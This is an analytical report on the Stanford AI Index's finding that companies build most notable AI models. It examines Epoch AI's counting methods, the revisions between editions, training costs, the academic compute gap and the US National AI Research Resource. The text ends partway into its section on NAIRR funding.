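# Nestor Maslej and the AI Index on industry and academia in frontier AI

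## Nestor Maslej, the AI Index and what counts as a notable model

Companies built more than 90% of the notable AI models released in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The AI Index is an annual report on trends in AI, first published in 2017. Epoch AI, a separate research group, keeps a database of AI models and marks some of them as notable. Stanford HAI counts the marked models by year and by the kind of organisation behind them. Of the 95 it counted for 2025, 87 came from industry, one from academia, and five from collaborations between the two, while two were labelled "other".

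Nestor Maslej led the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Index, when companies' lead over universities became widely known. How reliable that finding is depends on how Epoch AI selects the models and how each one is labeled.

### Who runs the AI Index

The Index began within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project. Stanford HAI describes it as an independent initiative housed at the institute. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International co-chair its 18-member steering committee. In January 2026 Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new members. Most of the committee work at universities, but it also includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. The institute separately campaigns for public research computing, so its policy positions should be kept separate from the Index's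 figures.

An undated profile on the OECD's AI website, *Nestor Maslej*, lists him as research manager at Stanford HAI, in charge of the AI Index and the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares countries' AI activity. He has briefed US policymakers and testified before the Canadian and Italian parliaments. He is also a fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, for which he writes opinion pieces on AI. Rise of AI's conference biography, *Nestor Maslej*, also lists him as editor-in-chief of the AI Index.

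Sha Sajadieh now holds that title. The full volume of the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), lists Sajadieh first among 23 authors and Maslej eighth. It still lists him among the Stanford researchers, and he contributed to five of its nine chapters, including the one that contains the model count. Each edition covers the previous year's models, so Maslej's editions end with the models of 2024, and the 2025 figure comes from Sajadieh's.

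### How a model becomes notable

Epoch AI started the database for a research paper on trends in computing and has since extended it to more than 3,700 models, going back to the 1950s. Staff look for new models with a weekly automated web search and by following publications, company announcements and the news. To be included, a model must have reliable documentation, learn from data, and have been trained, not just proposed in theory.

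Most entries go no further than that. In Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes the database field by field, only 1,128 of 3,731 models have a notability criterion against their name. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the criteria, and a model needs to meet only one of them:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater;
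- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for comparing models);
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as the above, at the discretion of Epoch AI's staff.

Two of these criteria inherently favour companies. A university laboratory can write an influential paper, but it rarely runs a product with a million users, and the cost criterion measures only money spent. The 1% clause also makes the cost criterion harder to meet over time. Once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million, the threshold rises above $1 million to 1% of that model's cost, so a model that would have qualified on cost a few years ago may no longer do so.

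Stanford HAI does not report how many of the 87 industry models qualified on cost or use alone, which would be useful to know. Epoch AI records the criteria for each model, so in principle the models could be recounted without those two.

The cost criterion is also fairly new. The *Epoch Database Guide*, whose edit history runs to February 2024, listed heavy use as a criterion but not cost. By January 2025 Epoch AI had added cost to its public description of the dataset. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry for this, so the exact date is unclear, but the change came before Stanford HAI took the data for the 2025 and 2026 editions. Few models cost a million dollars to train before the late 2010s, so the new criterion will mostly have added recent models, most of them from companies.

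Universities might be expected to qualify most easily through citations, but citations accumulate slowly. The threshold is 5,000 citations in documentation from June 2026, though Epoch AI's summary page for the same dataset still gives 1,000 in one place. Almost no paper reaches either number within a few months of publication. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) showed no academic models for 2024. Stanford HAI cautioned in a footnote that this meant only that Epoch AI had not identified any, and that highly cited papers can take years to become prominent.

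There is little sign of this late recognition so far. Carnegie Mellon University's total since 2014 was 25 notable models in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, while Stanford University's rose from 25 to 26. But one year is a short wait, and the caveat still seems fair.

Epoch AI considers its database most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and weaker in specialised areas such as audio generation. Prominent releases usually enter within days, but less prominent ones can take months. These gaps and delays probably cause the database to undercount universities more than companies. Stanford HAI reports, for instance, that most foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) in science come from collaborations across sectors, while industry dominates the market for general-purpose AI.

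### The snapshot

Epoch AI updates the database daily, so Stanford HAI has to choose a cutoff date for each edition. It used the data as of 12 February 2026 for the 2026 edition and as of 17 March 2025 for the 2025 edition. A model released in December 2025 had at most about ten weeks to be noticed, documented and marked as notable before the 2026 cutoff.

The totals depend heavily on when the data were retrieved, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models as well as new ones. The chart of models by type of access in the 2025 edition showed 61 notable models for 2024, while the same chart in the 2026 edition shows 98 for that year. For trends, a series from a single edition is therefore more reliable than numbers from different editions. Stanford HAI cautions that the dataset is "not a census of all AI models" and treats the trends as patterns within it.

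### Notable, frontier, largest and most cited

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Epoch AI uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability, but its documentation is inconsistent about the cut-off. *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute at its release, while *Records* uses the top five. Under either definition, there are far fewer frontier models than notable models. *Records* has 138 frontier models.

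Epoch AI also has a "large-scale" category, which covers any model trained with more than 10²³ operations. That threshold stays fixed as developers train larger models and the frontier moves up.

GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model from Google DeepMind, counts as notable even though it was far smaller than the leading language models of its day. Epoch AI accepts it as state of the art because it compared well with other weather models, which is enough to qualify.

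Stanford HAI does not always distinguish notable models from frontier models. The chapter on research and development attributes over 90% of "notable AI models" to industry, but the summary at the front of the volume calls them "notable frontier models". Even the chapter introduces the dataset as a way to see where frontier models come from. The looser wording probably does not exaggerate the companies' lead, since the chapter's charts show industry with the highest training compute. But readers may assume that universities and others make the remaining tenth of frontier models, which a count that includes small specialised models does not show.

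Stanford HAI also ranks the most-cited AI papers. Academia had more of the top 100 than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024, and industry's number fell to six in 2024. This is compatible with industry's lead in notable models, because the ranking covers papers and not models. Citation rankings also have the opposite bias, against industry. Stanford HAI noted in the 2025 edition that many company laboratories now publish less often or disclose less when they do, and a model without a detailed paper gives other researchers less to cite.

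### How the sector labels work

Epoch AI assigns each notable model to a sector based on its authors' affiliations. It labels a model "industry" if the authors work for private companies, "academia" if they work for universities or other academic institutions, and "industry-academia collaboration" if at least 30% come from each side.

If a paper has ten authors, three from a university and seven from a company, the model counts as a collaboration. With two and eight, it does not, and is presumably classed as industry. Long author lists make the threshold hard to reach. Meta's Llama 2 paper has 68 authors, and a team of that size could include 20 university researchers without changing the label. It is unclear how strictly anyone applies the rule, since Epoch AI also says the category is filled in automatically from the list of organisations. That list alone would not show what share of the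 authors came from each side.

Nonprofits do not fit neatly into the AI Index's sector categories. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit laboratory that publishes the OLMo language models. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI gave it as an example of a "research collective", one of nine sector categories in that year's chart. The 2026 chart has only four categories, and none is for nonprofits. That edition's chart of organisations marks Ai2 as a nonprofit with one notable model in 2025, so that model is most likely one of the two under "other" in the sector chart. Ai2's work therefore adds nothing to academia's share, although academic researchers may find it as useful as a university's.

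Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* takes its figures from the same database but moves any combination of sectors with fewer than 20 notable models into "Other". Its categories may therefore differ from the Index's, even for the same models.

The 2026 edition's chart of organisations credits Tsinghua University with four notable models in 2025, the University of Illinois with three, and Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the CUHK Shenzhen Research Institute with one each. That makes nine academic credits, although the sector chart shows only one academic model. The counts probably differ because the database can list several organisations for one model, and the organisation chart credits each of them, while the sector chart gives every model a single label.

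The previous edition shows a similar pattern. It counted no academic models for 2024, but its chart of organisations credited MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, with two models each. Those credits must have come from models that the sector chart put under another label, such as that year's five collaborations. In 2025, university researchers contributed to several notable models, but all except one had enough outside authors not to be classed as academic.

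## How the industry share has changed since 2014

Universities released most significant AI models until 2014, and companies have released most of them since. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, the first of the three editions that Maslej led, lists this finding among its research highlights. The 2024 and 2025 editions also include it.

The crossover year is approximate. Stanford HAI lists only 33 notable models for 2014 and 29 for 2015 in the 2026 edition, so adding or removing a few could move the crossover by a year.

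### The count edition by edition

The table gives each year's count as Stanford HAI first published it. The 2023 edition used the phrase "significant machine learning systems" for what later editions call notable models.

| Edition | Models of | Industry | Academia | Collaboration | Other | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2022 | 32 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 38 | 84.2% |
| 2024 | 2023 | 51 | 15 | 21 | 2 | 89 | 57.3% |
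| 2025 | 2024 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 61 | 90.2% |
| 2026 | 2025 | 87 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 95 | 91.6% |

The "other" column holds two models from research collectives for 2022, two from government for 2023, and one joint industry–government model for 2024.

Taken at face value, the last column shows industry's share falling from 84% to 57% and then rising to 90% a year later. Yet Stanford HAI describes the rise over the past decade as steady in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index.

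The low share for 2023 comes mostly from the 21 collaborations, which Stanford HAI called a new high. It concluded that the gap between industry and academia had "slightly narrowed", which is hard to reconcile with the first count for 2022. Measured from that count, industry's lead over academia grew from 29 models to 36, while the ratio between them fell from almost 11 to 1 to a little over 3 to 1. Stanford HAI was probably comparing 2023 with an updated figure for 2022, and the updates to that year were large.

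### Why the editions do not form one series

The table shows how each year's total changed as Epoch AI revised its database. A dash means the edition gives no total for that year.

| Models of | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | – | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | | | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | | | | 95 |

The totals in the last two columns come from charts that sort models by how developers released them. Stanford HAI warns that these totals may not fully match other totals in the chapter, but they equal the sector count for the newest year in each edition.

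In the figures first published for each year, the number of notable models more than doubled, from 38 in 2022 to 89 in 2023. In the 2026 edition, it rose about 31% over the same period, from 91 to 119.

The count for the newest year in each edition also tends to be too low. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported a fall from 105 models in 2023 to 61 in 2024, a drop of 42%. It suggested that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might be responsible. The 2026 edition revised those counts to 119 and 98, a drop of 18%, so much of the apparent decline had come from counting too early. The 2026 edition also reports a decline from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025, which a few late additions to the 2025 count would reverse.

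Revisions have also lowered the totals for earlier years. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37, and the totals for 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020 fell by smaller amounts. These losses included company models. The 2025 edition's chart of organisations lists 187 notable models for Google in 2014–24, and the 2026 edition's lists 191 for 2014–25. Since 12 of those 191 date from 2025, Google must have lost credit for about eight earlier models. Epoch AI may have raised its citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 between the two editions, which would explain why older models dropped out, but this is a guess.

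Of the revisions, the one to 2024 matters most for the sector shares. The 2026 edition gives no updated percentage for that year because Stanford HAI labels its sector chart only for the latest year. If Epoch AI kept all 61 original models under their original labels and added 37, industry's share for 2024 could now be anywhere from 56%, if none of the additions came from companies, to 94%, if all of them did. Stanford HAI writes that industry's share has continued to grow, which would put the revised 2024 figure below 91.6%.

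Our World in Data offers a download of the whole series from a single snapshot, last updated on 26 November 2026. It marks the 2026 figures as incomplete.

### Late recognition

Stanford HAI cautions that important academic papers can take years to become prominent. If so, academia's share of a given year's models should rise as those models age, and industry's should fall.

Industry's share of 2023 models rose from 57% in the first count to 60% in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition. With a total of 105 models, that means about 63 came from industry, 12 more than in the first count. All other sectors together gained only about four. One year is a short time for revisions, though, and the new cost criterion may have brought in more company models.

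In the 2023 edition, industry's share of the 2022 models was 84%. If the share really has risen steadily, it cannot have fallen to 60% in 2023, so the revised figure for 2022 is probably much lower. In that case, most of the 48 models that Epoch AI had added for 2022 by the time of the 2025 edition came from universities, collaborations or other groups outside industry. Some may have been models whose importance became clear only later, and others may have been missing because Epoch AI had not yet looked for them.

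Totals for individual universities also moved in different directions. The University of Washington's total since 2014 rose from 15 in the 2025 edition to 19 in the 2026 edition. The chart for 2025 includes some organisations with a single model but not the University of Washington, so the university had at most one model that year, and at least three of the four extra credits must belong to earlier years. The University of California, Berkeley, went from 22 to 20 between the same editions. These totals also include models built jointly with companies.

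### Testing the 2025 figure

Universities could look weaker than they are because of how collaborations are treated and because the count is made before some work has had time to gain recognition.

Counting every industry–academia collaboration as academic raises academia's share for 2023 from 17% (15 of 89) to 40% (36 of 89). The share rises less in later years, from zero to 8% for 2024 and from 1% (1 of 95) to 6% (6 of 95) for 2025.

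Even these figures overstate the role of universities. In July 2026, Our World in Data listed separate Epoch AI labels for collaborations that lean towards industry and those that lean towards academia. The Index's charts don't make this distinction. Counting only the academia-leaning collaborations would put the 2023 share between 17% and 40%.

Collaborations between industry and academia fell from 21 in the first count for 2023 to five in each of the next two years, so universities have lost ground as partners as well as on their own. Some of the fall may come from the 30% authorship rule, which is hard to meet when a company lists many authors.

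Late recognition of academic models could change the 2025 shares. If Epoch AI eventually added ten academic models to 2025 and nothing else, the total would rise to 105, industry's share would fall from 92% to 83%, and academia's would rise from 1% to 10%. Counting the five collaborations as academic would bring academia's share to 15%.

Ten more academic models would be a large increase on the one counted so far for 2025. But the 2024 count grew by 37 models between editions, and Epoch AI will find more company models for 2025 too. A more realistic test would therefore add 37 models to 2025, ten of them academic and 27 from industry, which would lower industry's share only to 86%.

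Adding 50 models from outside industry, and no new company models, would lower industry's share for 2025 to 60%, the figure Stanford HAI now gives for 2023. Adding 80 would push it below half. No plausible revision would therefore erase industry's lead in 2025, though its exact share could easily move by several percentage points. The size of the jump between 2023 and 2024 is much less certain, because the comparison was made when Epoch AI had been able to revisit its 2023 data but 2024 had only just ended.

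### Publications and citations

Universities' share is much larger when papers are counted. According to Stanford HAI, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government 12.4% and industry 11.5%. These figures cover English-language work in computer science and exclude publications whose authors' affiliations are unknown. In the United States, industry's share is about a quarter.

The previous edition put academia at 84.9% for 2023. Its share is unlikely to have really fallen by 17 percentage points in one year. The share of publications with no known country rose from 21% to 39% between the two editions, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the underlying records. Missing affiliations probably distorted the sector shares too. Universities are clearly ahead in both editions, but the difference between the editions is poor evidence that academia's share declined.

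The 100 most-cited papers of each year give a more selective measure. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI credited academia alone with 34 of them for 2021, 27 for 2022 and 42 for 2023. Industry alone had 17, 19 and 7. The two jointly produced 31, 35 and 25, so joint papers outnumbered purely academic ones in 2022.

Stanford HAI gives no 2024 figure for academia because the 2026 edition repeats the country chart where the sector chart should be.

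Company researchers contributed to more of the top 100 papers of 2024 than the six classified as industry papers. Google alone had seven, the same number as Stanford University, and Microsoft had five. Google's total can exceed the industry category's because the ranking by organisation also credits a company for papers it wrote with universities. The sector labels therefore leave out some of industry's contribution to cited research, as well as some of the universities' contribution to notable models.

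Academia can lead in cited research but build very few notable models because most research does not produce one. A highly cited paper may introduce a dataset, a benchmark or a training method, or survey a field. A team adds to the model count only by training a model that Epoch AI judges notable. There were about 258,000 AI publications in 2024 and, on the latest count, 98 notable models.

The difference is wider because developers keep some of their work secret. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and published it as open source for only four. Models whose code is withheld still count as notable, so industry's falling number of top papers may reflect a change in what companies publish more than in the research they do.

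### Where new PhDs go

Industry also employs most new AI PhDs, but the recent trend favours universities. Stanford HAI uses the Taulbee Survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, which records the jobs graduates take. In 2024, 62.75% of new AI PhDs went into industry and 31.59% into academia. The rest went into government, were self-employed or unemployed, or reported some other status.

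The numbers are clearer than the percentages:

| New AI PhDs entering | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 72 | 79 | 145 |
| Industry, academia and government together | 154 | 362 | 442 |

Almost equal numbers of graduates went to industry and academia in 2010. Industry's share of graduates entering the three sectors was 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% by 2024. The number going to industry was nearly flat over those two years, but Stanford HAI's summary of the chapter misleadingly describes industry's share as flat. Academia accounts for 66 of the 80 additional graduates since 2022, though the summary attributes all of the growth to it.

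Stanford HAI argues that these figures challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities, but they do so only for new graduates. A survey of first jobs does not record professors and experienced researchers who later leave for companies. Industry also still hires twice as many new PhDs as academia does.

Even so, the number of new PhDs choosing academia nearly doubled while academic models almost disappeared from the count, so a shortage of young researchers is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline. Since the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI has pointed instead to the data, computing power and money that state-of-the-art models require, which companies have in greater amounts.

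## Whether universities have been priced out

A common explanation for the near-absence of academic models is that universities cannot pay for the computing power. This explanation holds only if a leading model costs more than a university can spend and universities want to build one.

The explanation that universities have been priced out applies only to leading models. Universities still released 28 foundation models in 2023, compared with 108 from companies, according to Maslej's article *Inside The New AI Index* (Stanford HAI, 2024).

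### What Maslej has said

In that April 2024 article, Maslej gave four estimates of training costs. The original Transformer (2017), whose design underlies almost all large language models, cost about $900. RoBERTa Large, a 2019 language model, cost about $160,000. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. He discussed industry's lead over academia elsewhere in the article and did not say that cost had caused it.

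Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* says that rising costs have "effectively excluded universities" from developing leading foundation models of their own. Maslej said much the same in January 2025 in "Measuring and Visualizing AI", an episode of the Centre for International Governance Innovation's podcast *Policy Prompt*. Most AI systems come from industry, he said, and "that's just because they cost a lot of money to make". He added that developers at the cutting edge need access to capital, and therefore a commercial ecosystem that can support them.

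Maslej did not use the phrase "priced out" in the article or on the podcast. It is better known from a 2024 Washington Post article about the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other academics. According to the summary in Sumability's *As Big Tech Dominates AI, Academics Face Widening Resource and Talent Gaps*, Li and the other academics argued that technology companies' spending was pricing universities out of AI research.

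### What a leading model costs

By the Index's estimates, GPT-4 cost about 84,000 times as much to train as the Transformer, and Gemini Ultra about 206,000 times as much. Compared with RoBERTa Large, they cost about 490 and 1,200 times as much.

The comparison with the Transformer exaggerates how fast costs rose at the frontier, because the Transformer mattered for its design and not its size. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared only frontier models, defined as the top ten by training compute. Maslej is a co-author, and the AI Index helped to fund the work. Using the Index's method, the paper found that costs had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2016, which compounds to about 240-fold over the six years from 2017 to 2023.

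Epoch AI estimated training costs for the Index by multiplying the hours the chips ran by the cloud rental price at the time. It took the hardware details from papers, press releases and technical reports, and found enough information for only 48 of the 138 large models it considered. The estimates cover the final training run and leave out earlier experiments, failed attempts, staff and data.

Estimates for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 20, depending on what they cover:

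| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final training run: the hardware's loss of value, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Final training run at cloud rental prices | $78 million |
| The hardware's loss of value over the whole of development | $90 million |
| Training, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | over $100 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

Stanford HAI published the rental estimate and Altman's figure, and Cottier and colleagues the other three.

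For Gemini Ultra, the estimate based on rental prices is $191 million, while the estimate based on hardware and electricity is $30 million. The lower figure is less certain because Google uses its own chips and does not sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. They recommend the hardware and electricity method for estimating what developers actually spend. But the rental price is more relevant to a university, which cannot get Google's chips at cost.

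The largest American research universities each spend more than $1 billion a year on research across all fields, so one of them could in principle pay once to rent the computing power needed to train GPT-4. But companies keep training larger models, and no university could keep up with the rising cost for long. Cottier and colleagues projected that if the trend continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only a few large companies and government institutions could afford.

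### How companies took over the largest models

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models from an earlier version of Epoch AI's database. They excluded models that qualified only through wide use or deployment, and the database did not yet have a cost criterion, so neither of the criteria that favour companies in the Index's count affects their result.

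Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, universities working alone built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone built about 81%.

The gap was even wider among the largest language and image models. Companies working alone built 16 of the 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), while universities working alone built one. Academic teams sometimes got access to government supercomputers. One team trained ProtT5-XXL, a protein model, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but with less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

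Neil Thompson, a co-author, had described the same shift in 2023 with Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed. They found that industry's share of the ten largest models by parameter count, averaged over three-year periods, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The models came from the same database, so this is not independent confirmation. But they also checked 20 benchmarks in areas such as image recognition and translation. Companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020.

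The cost of training better explains why universities have stayed behind companies than why they first fell behind. Besiroglu and colleagues found that company teams came to dominate large-scale training in 2017. A year later, Google released BERT-Large, one of the most influential language models of its time, which cost about $3,300 to train by the Index's estimate. Cottier and colleagues put the computing cost of a model's whole development at up to about four times that of the final run, which would bring BERT-Large to up to about $13,000. Many university laboratories could have paid that, so the price of training cannot explain why BERT came from Google rather than a university, although other company models of the period cost far more.

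There is direct evidence that academics want more computing power than they can get. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that demand for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, had grown 25-fold since 2013 on Canada's national computing platform for researchers. In recent years, the platform had met only 20% of that demand. However, most of those researchers were probably not trying to train a leading model.

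Besiroglu and colleagues also examined about 1.2 million papers in 25 areas of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in an area's abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone, and a 2.4% fall in natural language processing. Rising costs may have driven academics out of these areas. But companies may also have entered the most profitable areas and brought their hardware with them, which would produce the same pattern.

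### Who has the computing power

At NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with company authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. About 30% of the company teams had better equipment than any academic team, while the rest used hardware that at least one academic team could match.

More recent comparisons are much more lopsided. Sumability cites Washington Post figures of 68 GPUs for Stanford and 350,000 for Meta, a ratio of more than 5,000 to 1. The Stanford number is so low that it probably describes one research group, not the whole university. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) puts companies' advantage over universities at more than 1,000 to 1.

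Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Companies' capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, while the public sector's grew 1.8-fold. The public sector, which includes both governments and universities, now has less than 20% of the total. Universities must have less than that, and probably far less, because governments run many of the largest public machines.

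Ownership is also concentrated among companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* cautions that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, about a tenth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports worldwide.

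Universities could also rent chips, but they lack the money to do so on this scale. The ownership figures therefore support the explanation only indirectly.

### Salaries, engineers, data and academic careers

Companies can also outbid universities for researchers. Stanford HAI has cited reports that Meta offered top AI researchers packages of $100 million or more. Ahmed told MIT Sloan that the flow of talent to industry leaves fewer academics to train the next generation. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* warns universities against competing with technology companies on salaries, partly because wage inequality within academia is already growing.

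Salaries probably matter more for senior researchers than for new graduates, since more new AI PhDs have been choosing academia. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for research and engineering staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four large models. A university with free computing would still have to hire those staff.

A university would need many people to train a frontier model. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4, and Google listed 941 to Gemini, though many of the Gemini contributors worked on it only part-time. Training on thousands of chips means dividing the work among them and repairing failures as they happen. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that PhD students usually work alone or in small teams, and that universities rarely employ the specialists who run large clusters. More money would help, but a university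 would also have to organise research differently.

Data is probably a weaker explanation, at least for language models, because developers have trained these models largely on text from the public web, which universities can collect too. Companies do collect some data that universities cannot. WhatsApp's users, for example, sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Companies have also begun to buy access to text, as Amazon did from the New York Times in 2025.

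Academic career incentives are a different kind of obstacle, because more money might not remove them. Academics advance by publishing new ideas, while a company can profit from a small improvement to a well-understood method. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that this leads academics towards a wider range of topics, many of which need little computing. Some universities might therefore choose not to build a leading model even if someone else paid for it.

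Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations had trained a notable share of the large models built outside industry. They credit government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which provide unusually generous funding and computing. Public institutions can evidently build large models when a government pays for them. But a dedicated laboratory can also hire engineers and set its own priorities, so an ordinary university with the same budget might not do as well.

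Cost is probably the main reason universities cannot now build leading models, and several other explanations are also financial. Maslej's "just because" is still too strong, since it leaves out how universities organise and reward research.

### Smaller and open-weight models

Maslej has also described trends that favour people with small budgets. On Policy Prompt, he said costs were still rising at the frontier, but the cost of training and running mid-range models was falling sharply. He gave more detail later in 2025 in an edited interview, Gradient Flow's *An In-Depth Look at the Stanford AI Index Report*.

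Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in May 2022. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini passed the same mark with about 4 billion. The cost of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on the test fell more than 280-fold, from about $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. Maslej said this took about a year and a half, though the dates are almost two years apart.

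These prices are for running a model after its developer has paid to train it, and each query costs little compared with training. Prices fall when better chips arrive or when a smaller model reaches the same score. But that score is fixed at GPT-3.5's level, and by October 2024 the best models were far ahead of it.

A new leading model has to beat the best current ones, and the companies that build them also benefit from better chips and methods. They have used the savings to train more powerful models, so total spending has kept rising. A university with $1 million for a training run in 2023 would have had one-fortieth of the estimated $40 million cost of GPT-4. If spending at the frontier grows 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, the same $1 million would cover about 1/550 of the cost of a leading model three years later. The university could train a better model than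 it could in 2023 but still be further behind the leading companies.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a stronger counterexample, because it reduced the cost of training itself. It reported spending less than $6 million on a model that competed with leading American ones. A large research grant could cover that, but the figure is only for the final training run. DeepSeek also needed staff, earlier experiments and a large cluster of chips. Maslej thought DeepSeek continued existing trends. He also mentioned that two start-ups, Inflection and Aleph Alpha, had stopped competing at the frontier because they could not keep up, so even companies with investors can find it too expensive.

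Open-weight models help universities more directly, because researchers can download and modify them. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one narrowed from about 8% in January 2024 to 2% in February 2025, according to Maslej. He credited Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, all of which were built by companies rather than universities.

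Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Ai2, is closer to what a university might build. It has about 32 billion parameters, while xAI's Grok 4 has an estimated 3 trillion. In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI nonetheless calls their results comparable on several benchmarks, including AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. It attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data, which universities can do.

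The edition's own chart is less favorable to Olmo. It lists "OLMo 3" at 78.1% on AIME 2025 and Grok 4 at 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many answers wrong. The chart may show an earlier version of Olmo than the text describes. Even so, Olmo is better evidence that a small model can be useful than that it can match a leading one.

Academics do a lot of research on models that companies release. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Turing Post describes open models as the main place where experimentation still happens.

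This work depends on what companies choose to publish. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. About 81% of all-academic teams had released their code, and the researchers' statistical model implies about 49% for all-company teams. The study is small, and it measures openness, not how closely anyone examined the models. But the researchers argue that less openness will mean less outside scrutiny, and that academics are well placed to criticise methods in which companies have invested heavily. Academics who have only a model's weights can test how it behaves, but they cannot repeat its training to find out why.

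## The argument for public research computing and the National AI Research Resource

Supporters of public research computing want the US government to give universities shared access to the chips, data and models that AI research needs. Their main proposal is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. The case for it has four premises:

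1. Companies build nearly all notable AI models.
2. Lack of computing power is a main reason universities build so few.
3. Research in the public interest is lost as a result.
4. Public computing on a scale the government can afford would restore that research.

The Index's count for 2025 supports the first premise, and the evidence on cost largely supports the second, at least for leading models. The Index provides much less evidence on whether research is being lost and whether public computing would bring it back.

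### How NAIRR came about

The campaign began before Maslej's first edition of the Index in 2023. Stanford HAI's campaign page, *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*, dates the first call by the institute's co-directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, to 2019. In 2020 leaders of US research universities jointly wrote to the federal government asking it to act, and large technology companies backed the idea that summer.

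Congress set up a task force to design the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In January 2023 the task force published a plan that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That July, members of both parties introduced the first CREATE AI Act, which would have made NAIRR permanent, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*.

NSF launched the pilot under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman said the pilot was still operating, as FedScoop reported in *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Trump's AI Action Plan later recommended a permanent operation. In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run an operations centre, and a year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

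### Legal status and funding

NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), introduced in April, went to the Commerce Committee. Neither chamber appears to have passed the legislation by early December 2026, and unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January.

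Passing the legislation would not by itself bring in much money. Neither the Senate bill nor the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), drafted for the June vote, includes a dollar figure. Both would let NAIRR accept donated resources and charge fees, as long as it keeps a free tier. MeriTalk reported that the 2025 House bill relied on donations from agencies and companies instead of new federal appropriations.

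The sums proposed or awarded so far differ greatly in size:

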